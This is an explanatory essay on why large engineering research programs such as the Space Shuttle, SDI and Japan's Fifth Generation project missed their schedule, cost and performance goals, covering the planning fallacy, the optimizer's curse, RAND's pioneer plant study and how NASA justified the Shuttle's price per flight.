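# Large engineering research programs that overpromised and missed their goals

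## The programs, and what counts as missing a goal

A large engineering research program is a long and costly effort to build a technology that nobody yet knows how to build. In the second half of the twentieth century, governments funded programs to develop a reusable spacecraft, a defence against nuclear missiles, a nuclear-powered aircraft, a computer that reasons by logic, and fusion power stations, and to sequence human DNA. All six programs depended on promises to their funders. Most of those promises included a date or a price, and only the sequencing project met both.

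Unlike building a bridge or a railway, these programs depend on discovery. Engineers who start a bridge may hit bad ground or rising steel prices, but they know that a bridge of that kind can stand. The engineers who began work on a nuclear-powered aircraft in 1946 had no such assurance. *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*, an audit by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), reports the explanation later given by the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for the reactor. The Commission said the work had started at the upper limits of nuclear technology and needed breakthroughs in materials, shielding and controls. The line between research and construction is not sharp, though. The Space Shuttle was closer to ordinary construction, at least in the view of President Nixon, who approved it. In *President Nixon’s 1972 Announcement on the Space Shuttle*, he said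 enough preparation had been done to start building "with full confidence of success".

Ordinary construction projects miss their targets too. When Eurotunnel sold shares in 1987 to pay for the tunnel under the English Channel, it told investors that 10 percent would be a reasonable reserve for unforeseen construction costs. The tunnel cost twice the forecast, adjusted for inflation. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) reports this case and also gives figures for 44 urban rail projects, which on average ran 45 percent over their cost forecasts and drew half the predicted passengers.

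New technology seems to make matters worse. The same article cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, of 44 "pioneer" chemical process plants. They cost more than twice their initial estimates, and a year after start-up about half of them produced less than 75 percent of their planned output. The comparison with railways is rough, because the industries differ and the estimates may date from different stages of planning. But the output figures suggest that research adds a risk of never reaching the planned performance. A railway that opens late can still carry trains at the planned speed, while the owners of many of the worst-performing plants permanently lowered their expectations.

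### Four kinds of miss

Judging whether a program is late or over budget requires a baseline, which is the approved schedule, cost and performance that people later compare it with. A milestone is an intermediate result with a date, meant to show progress toward the final goal. A program can reach a milestone and still be far from its goal. Engineers on the nuclear aircraft program, for example, used reactor heat to run turbojet engines on the ground, according to GAO, but no airplane ever flew on nuclear power.

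A program can miss its baseline on date, cost, performance (what it builds works less well than the specification required) or promised benefit (what it builds works, but does not bring the expected good). In practice, a program can miss on some of these and not others.

The Shuttle missed its target date. Nixon said it could carry a crew by 1978, but it first flew in April 1981, according to MPR News' *Space shuttle's legacy* (2011). It then kept flying for thirty years. The Channel Tunnel missed its cost target, as its owners got a working tunnel but paid double the planned cost.

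The Shuttle is also an example of a program that missed its performance goals. In *Space Shuttle Costs*, Pielke (2011) recalled that he and his colleague Rad Byerly had assessed the program in 1992 and found it only "slightly over budget" but "severely short in capability". The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the orbiter Columbia was harsher. In the passage that Spaceflight Now reproduced, the board found that the vehicle had fallen short of every original requirement it listed: safety, reliability, cost, ease of maintenance and quick preparation for the next flight.

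Japan's Fifth Generation computer project is the clearest case of a missed benefit. According to Kahaner (1993), *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, the original plan was to spend ten years building a prototype with a thousand processors that would perform between 100 million and one billion logical inferences (elementary steps of deduction) per second. The project took eleven years because its managers added one for evaluation and improvement. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, confirmed that it had reached 100 million inferences per second, the bottom of the planned range. IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* describes two machines, the larger of which had 512 processors, about half the planned number. On date and performance, the project was a near miss or a modest success,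 depending on how strictly one judges it. Bibel estimated that its economic effect was "probably close to zero".

Bibel nevertheless called the project an outstanding success. He listed several ways to judge such a project. An accountant would check the original list of targets, a journalist would compare the results with what the public had come to expect, and an economist would look for economic impact. Bibel preferred to ask what the world would have been like without the project, counting the researchers it trained and its scientific results. His report is dated 4 June 1992. The next day, a *New York Times* story, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project was ending without having met many of its goals or produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted.

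Bibel warned his readers that he might be biased, having shared the project leaders' vision since 1979. Even so, his question is the right one for deciding whether the money was well spent. But it doesn't address whether a program did what its sponsors said it would do, and it is much easier to answer generously. The Atomic Energy Commission made the same argument about the nuclear aircraft, saying that the materials and shielding data had been of great value to the space effort and that the savings would be impossible to calculate. That may well be true, but benefits that can't be calculated are a poor answer to a clearly missed target.

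### When the baseline moves

Whether a program met its cost goal depends heavily on the baseline. Pielke and Byerly found the Shuttle close to its budget in 1992, yet MPR News put its final price at more than twice the $90 billion that NASA originally calculated. The two judgements cover different periods and probably different budgets, so they need not conflict. Total spending can also understate a miss when a program delivers less than planned. An agency that flies less often than planned saves money on flying, so its yearly spending stays near the plan while the cost of each flight climbs. Pielke put the average over the Shuttle's life at about $1.5 billion per launch. The Sydney Opera House was also a scaled-down version of its original design, so even its enormous cost overrun understates how far the project missed its goals.

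Some programs hardly had a baseline. A congressional committee complained in 1959 that the nuclear aircraft program still had no firm objectives after thirteen years. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defence program that President Reagan announced in 1983, had a grand aim but a modest formal commitment. According to GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), Reagan decided to investigate whether nuclear missiles could be made "impotent and obsolete", and the Department of Defense was to decide in the early 1990s whether to develop defences against a massive Soviet attack. The design also kept changing. Conahan (1991), in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program*, told Congress that the estimated cost of acquiring the first version fell from $145.7 billion in June 1987 to $55.3 billion in 1989, when planners introduced a new kind of interceptor. One cannot say whether a system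 like that ran over budget, because the two estimates are for different systems.

The Human Genome Project had an unusually clear baseline. Congress was told at the outset that the work would cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and finish by the end of 2005. NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, reports that the project finished two and a half years early and cost $2.7 billion. The yearly figures in the Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* add up to about $3.8 billion for 1988 to 2003, most likely because they are not adjusted for inflation and include two years before the official start. Comparing that total with the original $3 billion would wrongly suggest an overrun.

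### The six programs side by side

| Program | Years | Sponsor | Promise | Spending | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle | 1972–2011 | NASA | Crewed flight by 1978; operating costs as low as a tenth of existing launchers' | Over $192 billion for 1971–2010, in 2010 dollars (Pielke) | First flight in 1981; about $1.5 billion per launch |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | 1983–1993 | US Department of Defense | A defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete | $30.4 billion through fiscal 1993 (GAO) | Narrower mission from 1991; renamed in 1993 with no such defence built |
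| Nuclear-powered aircraft | 1946–1961 | US Air Force and Atomic Energy Commission | A military airplane with nuclear propulsion | About $1.04 billion (GAO) | No nuclear-powered flight and no prototype airplane |
| Fifth Generation computer | 1982–1993 | Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry | A thousand-processor prototype for reasoning from stored knowledge | About 54 billion yen (Kahaner) | Lower speed target met; almost no economic effect by 1992 |
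| Magnetic fusion | 1950s to the present | Several governments | A demonstration power plant around 2000, under a US law of 1980 | No single total across national programs | No power plant yet |
| Human Genome Project | 1990–2003 | US National Institutes of Health and Department of Energy | The human DNA sequence by the end of 2005 for about $3 billion | $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars (NHGRI) | Finished early and under budget |

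The sums in the spending column are in the money of different years, so they don't rank the programs by size. A dollar bought far more in the 1950s than in 2010, so the nuclear aircraft program was much larger than its billion dollars suggests. According to Time's *Grounded by the Budget*, President Kennedy thought when he cancelled it that a first experimental flight would cost at least another billion. Magnetic fusion uses magnetic fields to hold a gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. Unlike the other programs, it is a field of research with many projects and sponsors, so its promises have to be judged one at a time.

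### Three explanations of a wrong forecast

A program can miss its baseline because the work went badly or because the baseline was wrong. Flyvbjerg and colleagues sort the reasons for wrong forecasts into three groups. The first is honest error, in which planners believe their own low estimate. The second is strategic misrepresentation, in which planners know that the true cost, time or risk is higher and hide it to win approval. The third is bad luck, in which the forecast was reasonable but something unlikely went wrong.

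Managers usually blame overruns on bad luck. Luck cannot be the main explanation across many projects, because it should bring some of them in under budget, and in one study of major projects in 20 countries, nine out of ten overran. Honest error and deliberate understatement are much harder to tell apart, since both produce estimates that are too low. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that many of the promises made to get the Shuttle approved could never have been achieved, which counts against bad luck but doesn't show whether the people who made the promises knew this.

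People close to a project occasionally estimate how much of its overrun came from a budget understated for political reasons. The Sydney Opera House had a published budget of 7 million Australian dollars and cost 102 million, an overrun of about 1,400 percent. Kim Utzon, the architect's son, said that the published figure was political and about an eighth of the real budget. That would make the real budget roughly 56 million and the true overrun somewhat under 100 percent, with politics explaining the rest. He had his father's reputation to defend, so the exact split is somewhat doubtful. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues also say that the first budget was set low to win approval before an election.

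### AI alignment, and a warning about the cases

AI alignment is the effort to get an AI system to reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when no one can check its work. It fits the definition of a research program given above because nobody yet knows how to do this for systems much more capable than people. Some alignment programs have still set dates. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team that aimed to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of aligning such systems.

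The table alone can't show what caused these programs to fail, or which causes to look for in alignment research. Most of these cases are famous because they missed their goals, and a trait that all the failures share may be just as common among successes. Studying only the Shuttle and SDI, for example, might suggest that bold promises to a legislature doom a program, but the Human Genome Project started with one too, and NHGRI recalls that many scientists were deeply skeptical of its schedule and budget. To identify what causes a miss, we would need to compare these programs with ones that met their dates under similar conditions.

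Case histories can show how a low estimate got through a review, or how a design changed while the deadline stayed the same, but not how often these things happen. The figures for rail lines and process plants are better evidence of frequency because they cover whole sets of projects, but hardly any of those projects required a discovery on the scale of a flying reactor or a missile shield.

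## Why estimates of time and cost come out too low

Estimates usually come out too low even when planners are honest and have nothing to gain from a low figure. Psychologists attribute part of the error to how people think about their own plans. Another part is arithmetic and affects even planners with good judgement. Engineers estimating the cost of a new technology also can't price equipment they don't yet know they will need.

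### The inside view

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) described what they called the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department that they published as an article in 1979. The fallacy is predicting that one's own project will go faster or cost less than similar past projects did, even when one knows that record. It is a form of optimism bias, the systematic and unintended tendency to expect better outcomes than occur. The same person can be pessimistic about projects in general and still be confident about their own.

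Kahneman and Tversky argued that estimates come out too low because forecasters work from the details of their own plan, which psychologists now call taking the inside view. Forecasters who take the outside view start from how similar projects turned out. People neglect the outside view even when they have the information for it, Kahneman and Tversky argued, and knowing a project in detail makes the neglect worse because the project then seems unique. If they are right, research programs are especially prone to this mistake, because their engineers know the design intimately and can truthfully say that nobody has built one before.

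Kahneman himself once underestimated how long a project would take. *Beware the 'inside view'* describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. One member was Seymour Fox, a dean of education and an expert in curriculum development. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed syllabus and a couple of chapters, and everyone felt the work was going well. Kahneman then asked each person to write down how long it would take to get a complete draft to the education ministry. According to the account reprinted in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months.

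Next he asked Fox, who had just written down much the same figure as everyone else, how other teams had done at the same task. According to *The outside view*, Fox replied that about 40 percent of them had never finished, and that he couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also rated his present colleagues as below average, "but not by much". The textbook took eight years, and nobody ever used it.

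The story is weak evidence because it is a bit too neat and Kahneman told it in support of his own theory. In the same McKinsey Quarterly article, he granted that Fox's informal survey was not up to scientific standards. The story is still interesting because Fox knew both the record and the plan, yet the record had no effect on his forecast until someone asked him about it.

### Students who knew they were usually late

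Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested the idea on university students. They first telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis. Each student gave a best estimate of when they would hand it in, a date if everything went as well as possible, and a date if everything went as badly as possible. The course coordinator then recorded when each thesis arrived.

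| Forecast | Average days predicted | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 48.7% |
| Actual time taken | 55.5 | – |

On average, the students took 64 percent longer than their best estimates, and more than half of them missed even their worst-case date. The averages understate the delay because they leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Students who predicted a longer wait generally did take longer, with a correlation of 0.77. The forecasts could therefore have helped someone guess the order in which the students would finish, even though they were a poor guide to the actual dates.

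Buehler and colleagues tested whether the students had only been trying to look good or naming a date they hoped for. They had another 104 students each pick a school task and a household or personal task that they meant to finish within a week. Half of them knew that the researchers would compare their predictions with the results, and they were just as optimistic as the rest. The school tasks took 10.7 days on average instead of the predicted 5.8. The students had felt 74 percent sure, on average, of finishing these tasks on time, but only 37 percent did.

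In one study, 78 students spoke their thoughts into a tape recorder while they predicted when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71 percent of a student's thoughts were about plans for getting the work done. Only 3 percent were about possible problems, and 7 percent were about past experience, almost all of it past successes.

When the researchers asked, most of the students could remember finishing something late, but they didn't think they could learn much from it. Independent raters judged the students' reasons for their own lateness to be more temporary and more specific to one occasion than the reasons the students gave for a friend's. Buehler and colleagues give the example of an academic who blames an unfinished pile of weekend work on a visit from the in-laws, and expects to get through the pile this weekend because the in-laws are away. The visit may really have caused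 the delay, but something else can go wrong this time.

Buehler and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in this evidence. The students chose which late project to describe, so they may have picked occasions that really were exceptional.

### Corrections that half work

Reminding people of how they did on past work may not correct their optimism. Buehler and colleagues studied 123 students who had one or two weeks to complete a one-hour computer tutorial. Some first described how they had done on similar assignments, and typically remembered finishing about a day before the deadline. The researchers told them to keep this in mind, but their forecasts were as optimistic as those of students who got no reminder.

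A third group had to work out the date they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern, and then describe how that could plausibly happen. This removed the bias, as they predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0. Sixty percent of them finished within the time they had predicted, compared with 29 percent of the students who got no reminder.

But the individual forecasts were no more accurate. They missed by 1.9 days on average, against 1.8 for students without a reminder. Some students had become too pessimistic, and their errors cancelled out the others' in the group average. A separate group of students, asked to predict when a stranger would finish the tutorial, did no better. They paid far more attention to the stranger's record, but guessed 8.5 days on average when the true figure was 6.8. Forecasts whose errors largely cancel would be useful to an agency budgeting for a hundred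 projects, but less so to someone running a single program.

Adding a safety margin doesn't solve the problem of low estimates. Kahneman and Tversky warned that planners who add one tend to start from their original figure and stay too close to it.

Later researchers have found the same underestimation in many settings. *Backward planning*, a study of whether planning backwards from the finish helps, cites several experiments on personal, academic and work tasks. Kahneman and Tversky had cited a 1970 study of engineers who underestimated how long power station repairs would take.

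How much people underestimate depends on the task and their incentives. *The Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier, 2008), a set of lecture slides on an economic model of the error, lists laboratory results in which the error disappeared when the task was not unpleasant, grew when people had an incentive to finish quickly, and shrank when they had an incentive to predict accurately. Kahneman and Tversky held that it often persists even when planners are penalized for underestimating. Both can be right if penalties reduce the error without removing it. A sponsor who presses a team for speed may therefore get worse forecasts, even if everyone on the team is honest.

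The experiments show that honest people readily make this error. But a student's tutorial is very different from a billion-dollar program with thousands of staff and several layers of review, so the results don't establish how large the error is in such programs.

### Eight steps and five bids

The inside view, an estimate based on the details of the plan itself, is more likely to mislead when the plan is long. A builder can finish on time only if the materials arrive on schedule, the workers don't strike and the weather is normal. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that even when each possible problem is unlikely, the chance of at least one occurring can be substantial.

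Suppose that a program has eight steps, that each has a 90 percent chance of finishing on time, and that a delay in one step has no bearing on the others. The chance that every step finishes on time is 0.9 multiplied by itself eight times:

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

A manager could correctly judge that each step of a plan is likely to finish on time, even though the plan as a whole will probably be delayed. For a plan with eight independent steps to have a 90 percent chance of finishing without a delay, each step would need a chance of nearly 99 percent. In a program that depends on discoveries, 70 percent per step might be more realistic, which would give the whole plan a chance of about 6 percent.

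The steps in a real project are rarely independent. If one shortage of skilled welders would hold up several steps at once, the chance that every step finishes on time is better than 43 percent, but the delays will be worse when they happen. Teams can also make up for a late step by finishing another one early, though it is unclear how often they do. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said they finished about three quarters of their projects on the day of the deadline, so they seldom had time to carry forward.

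Choosing between estimates creates a different problem. Suppose a government wants to build something that will cost 100, whichever of five companies does the work. Each company makes an honest estimate. The estimates are right on average but follow a bell curve around 100 with a standard deviation of 20, so about two thirds fall between 80 and 120. The government chooses the company with the lowest estimate.

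The lowest of five draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.16 standard deviations below the middle. The expected winning bid is therefore

100 − 1.16 × 20 ≈ 77

Suppose five companies bid independently on work that will cost 100. Each is as likely to guess high as low, and their guesses vary enough that the lowest is typically about 77. If the lowest bid wins, the winner typically ends up about 30 percent over its bid. The winning bid is too high only if all five companies guess high, which is a 1 in 32 chance. The bias comes entirely from picking the lowest bid, since no company has lied or is biased in its own estimate.

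Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment on average, even if the estimates are unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* and showed that it applies to any choice based on uncertain estimates. The expected disappointment grows with the number of options. In their example with three equally good options, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, it is 0.85 standard deviations, compared with 1.16 for five.

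The example with five bids is close to the worst case because all the companies are equally good. When the options differ in quality, the best one often wins on merit and the disappointment is smaller. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this after correcting an error in their simulations.

The remedy is to distrust extreme figures. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes how Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did a second team that published a year later. Here, this means moving each estimate toward the group's average, with noisier estimates moved further. In the example, a government that budgeted for the average of the five bids would expect to pay 100.

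Choosing the lowest estimate particularly favors untried technology. Suppose that all five companies' designs would really cost 100. Four of the companies offer a familiar design, with a standard deviation of 5 in the cost estimates, and the fifth offers a new design, with a standard deviation of 30. The new design will have the lowest estimate more than two times in five, compared with one in five if all the estimates were equally uncertain, because people know less about what it costs.

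### Pricing a plant that nobody has built

The best evidence from industry is RAND's study of 44 process plants in the United States and Canada, *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981). Most of the plants used some technology that was new at commercial scale, and a few standard ones served for comparison. The data, about 400 pieces of information per plant, came from 34 companies, mainly in oil, chemicals and minerals. Forty of the plants had usable cost records, with 106 estimates from different stages of the work.

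| When the company made the estimate | Number of estimates | Average share of final cost | Usual expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During research and development | 7 | 49% | ±40% |
| Before completing the project definition | 18 | 62% | ±30% |
| On completing the project definition | 30 | 78% | ±20% |
| With engineering at least 30% complete | 27 | 83% | ±10% |
| With engineering nearly complete | 24 | 93% | ±5% |

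Project definition is the stage at which a company settles the layout, the main equipment and the likely site. The finding that these plants cost twice their first estimates is based on only seven estimates from the research stage, but later estimates were also too low on average. At every stage, the average shortfall exceeded the margin that estimators usually allowed.

Merrow and colleagues adjusted the percentages for the explanations managers usually offer: inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather, and owners' decisions to build a bigger plant or make a different product. Together, these factors accounted for only about a quarter of the average underestimate.

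Merrow and colleagues then used regression, a statistical method that separates the effects of several factors, to find what predicted the ratio of a plant's estimated cost to its final cost. The two most important factors were unproven technology and how much the company knew about its own project. For every 10 percent of a plant's estimated cost that went on process steps new to commercial use, the ratio fell by about 3 percentage points. Project knowledge was scored from 2 (design finished, site surveyed) to 8 (no engineering and no site). Each step toward 8 lowered the ratio by 4 points, or by more than 6 if the process was still in research. Trouble with chemical impurities and a large number of process steps also lowered the ratio, while estimates that included more of the project's costs had higher ratios. The full equation accounted for 83 percent of the variation.

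For a plant with six process steps and an estimate of average inclusiveness, the equation gives an estimate of 101 percent of the final cost if the technology is entirely proven, impurities are no trouble and the design is complete. If half the cost is instead in unproven steps, impurities are a moderate problem, the process is still in research and the definition score is 7, the equation gives 44 percent, so the plant will cost more than twice its estimate.

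Missing information tends to make estimates too low because estimators can only price what is on the drawings. As engineers learn more about a new process, they often find that it needs something extra, such as a unit to remove impurities or a costlier alloy to resist corrosion, and rarely that they can leave something out. Estimators also tend to price plants for an imaginary site, which Merrow and colleagues called "Anytown, U.S.A.", and real sites nearly always cost more.

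New technology also hurt performance. Merrow and colleagues measured output between the seventh and twelfth months after start-up, when companies normally expected at least 85 percent of design capacity. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94 percent, and the others averaged 66 percent. Each additional new step lowered output by almost 10 percentage points. Output depended on the number of new steps rather than the money spent on them, probably because the steps form a chain and a cheap one can stop the whole plant. Output was also lower where engineers had calculated the flows of heat and material from theory instead of taking them from earlier plants, and where the plant handled solids instead of liquids or gases.

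Merrow and colleagues found that companies' estimates did not improve over the roughly twelve years that the data covered, even though the companies had built plants before. One reason is that most of a company's plants are fairly standard, and ordinary estimating methods work reasonably well for those. Some companies kept no usable records. Others investigated a failure, found the immediate cause and concluded that it wouldn't happen again. Buehler's students reasoned in much the same way about their late essays.

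The sample may be biased, because the companies chose which plants to submit, although RAND asked them not to pick any just because it had gone badly. The equation fits the plants used to build it, and Merrow and colleagues warned against applying its exact numbers elsewhere. Companies had also decided to build all of these plants, presumably in part because the estimates looked good, so some of the underestimation may be the optimizer's curse. But the main finding probably applies beyond chemical plants. *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies*, a RAND review by Merrow, Chapel and Worthing (1979), had already linked estimation errors in several types of system to new technology and poor definition.

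### How much honest error can explain

The RAND data also offer some evidence on whether estimators were lying. Managers had rejected some estimates as too high and sent them back to be reduced, and the reduced figures usually turned out even less accurate. Merrow and colleagues excluded these known cases from the cost analysis, yet the earliest remaining estimates still came to only about half the final cost. Less obvious pressure may well have affected those estimates too, since Merrow and colleagues noted that people selling a new process have strong reasons to make it look cheap, and that vague plans leave room for wishful assumptions.

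When an unproven technology costs twice what engineers estimated during research, the overrun alone is poor evidence of deceit. A schedule overrun of 50% is also poor evidence, since the thesis students ran that late with no sponsor to impress. Honest error is a less plausible explanation for a tenfold overrun, or for an estimate that stays low after the design is complete. Showing that planners misled their sponsors requires evidence of what they believed at the time, such as a higher internal estimate that they did not disclose.

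## How the Space Shuttle was sold on a low price per flight

NASA first wanted the Space Shuttle as a ferry to and from a space station. President Nixon would not pay for the station, so NASA justified the Shuttle as a way to save money instead. It argued that a reusable spacecraft would put satellites into orbit more cheaply than rockets that fly once. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA told the White House at the start of 1972 that it could develop the Shuttle for $5.15 billion and then fly it for $7.7 million a flight. Development cost only 15 percent more than projected, but each flight cost many times the estimate, largely because the planners had assumed far more flights than the Shuttle ever made.

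### Enough flights to pay for itself

According to T. A. Heppenheimer's NASA history *The Space Shuttle Decision* (National Space Society edition), the White House budget office made NASA argue for the Shuttle in economic terms. NASA planned to spend billions in the 1970s to save money in the 1980s. Because a dollar saved later is worth less than a dollar spent now, the budget office asked NASA to discount future costs and savings at 10 percent a year. At that rate, a dollar saved in 1985 was worth about 24 cents in 1970.

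The office's own staff had already tried the calculation in August 1969, comparing the Shuttle with the Titan III, an existing single-use rocket. They worked out the total saving through 1985 and the rate of return, which is the discount rate at which the Shuttle would break even.

| Flights per year | Saving before discounting | Rate of return |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | $0.5 billion | 1.5% |
| 36 | $1.5 billion | 4% |
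| 40 | $2.0 billion | 5% |
| 45 | $5.0 billion | 8% |
| 55 | $6.0 billion | 9% |

These figures gave anyone who wanted a Shuttle a reason to forecast more flights. Even 55 flights a year fell slightly short of 10 percent, and that case required the military to launch twice as often as it then did. But the Air Force was about to replace its small spy satellites with larger ones that it would launch much less often.

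NASA also spent little on launches, so it could not save much there. Its budget request for 1971 included $125 million for single-use rockets, under 4 percent of the total. Robert Lindley, the NASA engineering director in charge of the economics, looked for savings in the satellites instead. Satellites were expensive partly because engineers had to make them very light and could not repair them in orbit. Lindley argued that the Shuttle's large cargo bay would let manufacturers build heavier satellites from cheap standard parts, and that astronauts could fix or retrieve the ones that failed.

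NASA hired Mathematica, a firm founded by the economist Oskar Morgenstern, to do the full analysis, which Klaus Heiss led. Mathematica took its main inputs from other contractors. The Aerospace Corporation collected lists of the missions that NASA, the Air Force and a commercial satellite company hoped to fly, and Lockheed estimated how much cheaper the satellites would be. The lists added up to 736 flights between 1978 and 1990, or about 57 a year, and each additional flight was projected to cost $4.6 million. Mathematica reported in May 1971 that the Shuttle would pay for itself at 39 flights a year.

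On launch costs alone, the Shuttle came out more expensive than existing rockets even with 736 flights, at $18.3 billion against $14.7 billion. An estimated saving of almost $18 billion from cheaper satellites more than made up the difference.

That month the budget office told NASA to expect no more than about $1 billion a year for development. The agency replaced its fully reusable design with one that had a throwaway fuel tank and simpler boosters. In *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System*, Heiss and Morgenstern (1972) repeated the calculation for the new design, assuming 514 or 624 flights over twelve years, and found that it would break even at 25 to 30 flights a year. In their tables for 514 flights, before discounting, launches cost about $12.2 billion with either the Shuttle or existing rockets, so the entire saving of $7.3 billion came from the satellites.

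Heiss and Morgenstern qualified their findings fairly carefully. They wrote that the government should build a reusable launcher only if someone could show conclusively what it was for, and that their larger estimate of the benefit came from taking the mission forecasts "at face value". But they also gave NASA the conclusion it needed by calling the economic case very strong, at one point in capital letters.

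### Fixed costs and the cost of one more flight

Launch pads, control rooms and trained engineers cost about the same each year whether a spacecraft flies often or seldom. Other costs, such as fuel and a new fuel tank, arise only when it flies. Economists call the cost of one more flight the marginal cost. The average cost is then

cost per flight = (annual fixed cost ÷ flights per year) + marginal cost

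Suppose, purely for illustration, that the fixed cost is $250 million a year and the marginal cost is $5 million. At 50 flights a year, each flight costs

250 ÷ 50 + 5 = $10 million

At 5 flights a year, each costs

250 ÷ 5 + 5 = $55 million

With the same spacecraft and staff, flying a tenth as often cuts the yearly cost only from $500 million to $275 million. The $4.6 million that NASA quoted in 1971 was a marginal cost, which excludes fixed costs.

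The full cost of a flight also includes a share of the development cost. In March 1972 NASA told Congress that the Shuttle would put a pound into orbit for about $160, compared with $900 to $5,600 for existing rockets. Senator Walter Mondale asked GAO, the government's auditor, to check. Its *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973) used NASA's own estimates and arrived at $3,500 a pound, slightly more than the $3,100 for existing rockets.

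NASA had calculated its figure of $160 a pound by dividing the cost of a launch by the 65,000 pounds that a full Shuttle could carry. In its own list of missions, the average load was only 12 percent of that, which raises the cost to about $1,300 a pound. NASA had also left out $8.1 billion for developing and buying the Shuttle. Spread over the 4.6 million pounds that NASA planned to launch by 1990, this adds about $1,760 a pound. Other launch costs account for the remaining $400 or so of GAO's figure. NASA replied that GAO's figure would confuse people and had no place in a cost-benefit analysis. GAO agreed that its figure didn't measure economic benefit, but pointed out that NASA had introduced the $160 figure in a statement about economic benefit.

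During the audit, NASA gave GAO a new forecast that raised the number of flights from 581 to 779 and the claimed saving from $5.2 billion to $16 billion. GAO observed that nearly all of the extra saving came from cost estimates for satellites, most of which had no detailed design yet.

### What a flight actually cost

The Shuttle flew 135 missions in thirty years, according to *Living and Working in Space*, a hobbyist history by Bricks in Space. It averaged between four and five flights a year and peaked at nine in 1985. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA had expected to prepare a returned orbiter for its next flight in 10 working days, but by the end of 1985 the average was 67 days. A mission then cost more than $140 million, seven times the original projection adjusted for inflation.

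The low flight rate explains only part of the high cost per flight. *Setting Space Transportation Policy for the 1990s*, a Congressional Budget Office report written after the loss of the orbiter Challenger in 1986, put the marginal cost of a flight at $65 million. The board's comparison implies that the promised price was about $20 million in the money of the time. Even if NASA had flown so often that the fixed cost per flight fell to nothing, a flight would still have cost about three times the promised price. Besides overestimating how often the Shuttle would fly, NASA had underestimated the work each flight needed.

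Published figures for the cost of a Shuttle flight differ greatly because they include different expenses. Pielke's lifetime average of about $1.5 billion, in 2010 dollars, counts everything spent on the program since 1971, including development. NASA used to give an average of about $450 million, which is roughly a typical year's operating budget divided by that year's flights and excludes development and the purchase of orbiters. The marginal cost is lower still and is useful for deciding whether to add one flight to the next year's schedule. The lifetime average is the right figure for judging the original decision to build the Shuttle, since the program was supposed to earn back its development cost.

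### What the planners believed

NASA had a clear motive for strategic misrepresentation, because it had few other large projects once the Moon landings ended. But whether it misrepresented the Shuttle's low price per flight depends on whether its planners believed the figure. If they did, it was an honest mistake, even if a convenient one.

Some NASA officials thought little of the numbers. Joseph McGolrick, a manager of advanced programs, later recalled that Lindley had collected guesses from headquarters staff, who objected that nobody could know the answers. In an interview that Heppenheimer quotes, McGolrick called the result "a totally subjective, qualitative kind of justification". He also said that the satellite users NASA contacted had no interest in refurbishing old satellites, which they regarded as junk. Another official, Philip Culbertson, remembered communications companies saying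 that they would not want to test their satellites extensively in low orbit, because unfolding and refolding the solar panels was too risky. NASA still continued to count large savings from repairing and reusing satellites.

The most damaging testimony came from Robert Thompson, who managed the Shuttle program in the 1970s. He told the Columbia board at a public hearing in 2003 that no reasonable person had expected 50 flights a year. He said his team had never thought the Shuttle would exceed 10 or 12, and that the factory for its fuel tanks could be expanded to support 24. Thompson was speaking thirty years later, when the outcome was known, so he may have remembered more skepticism than he felt at the time. The size of the factory is better evidence, if he remembered it correctly, because it reflects what NASA was willing to pay for in the 1970s.

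The engineers seem to have sincerely believed that flights would be cheap. They had seen the X-15, a rocket-powered research airplane, fly again after as little as six working days. One of the engines from the Moon program had run 103 times on a test stand, for a total of six and a half hours, without an overhaul. Airlines were beginning to use onboard computers to find faults, and engineers expected these to replace much of the ground crew. Max Hunter of Lockheed told a university audience in 1970 that a flight might cost $350,000, far less than NASA ever promised the budget office. If the engineers had been understating the price to win approval, they probably would not have given their colleagues an even lower figure.

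The budget ceiling could also have produced low estimates without any dishonesty. The two-stage design would have cost $9.9 billion to develop. Heppenheimer recounts that within a few months contractors were offering versions for between $4 billion and $7.5 billion, mostly near the bottom of that range. Heiss and Morgenstern wrote that NASA and its contractors had studied hundreds of designs. When people search that many uncertain estimates for one that fits under a ceiling, they tend to choose a design whose cost has been underestimated, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. NASA then saved on development by accepting higher costs later. For instance, it chose solid-fuel boosters largely because they were cheaper to develop, although it expected them to cost more to operate.

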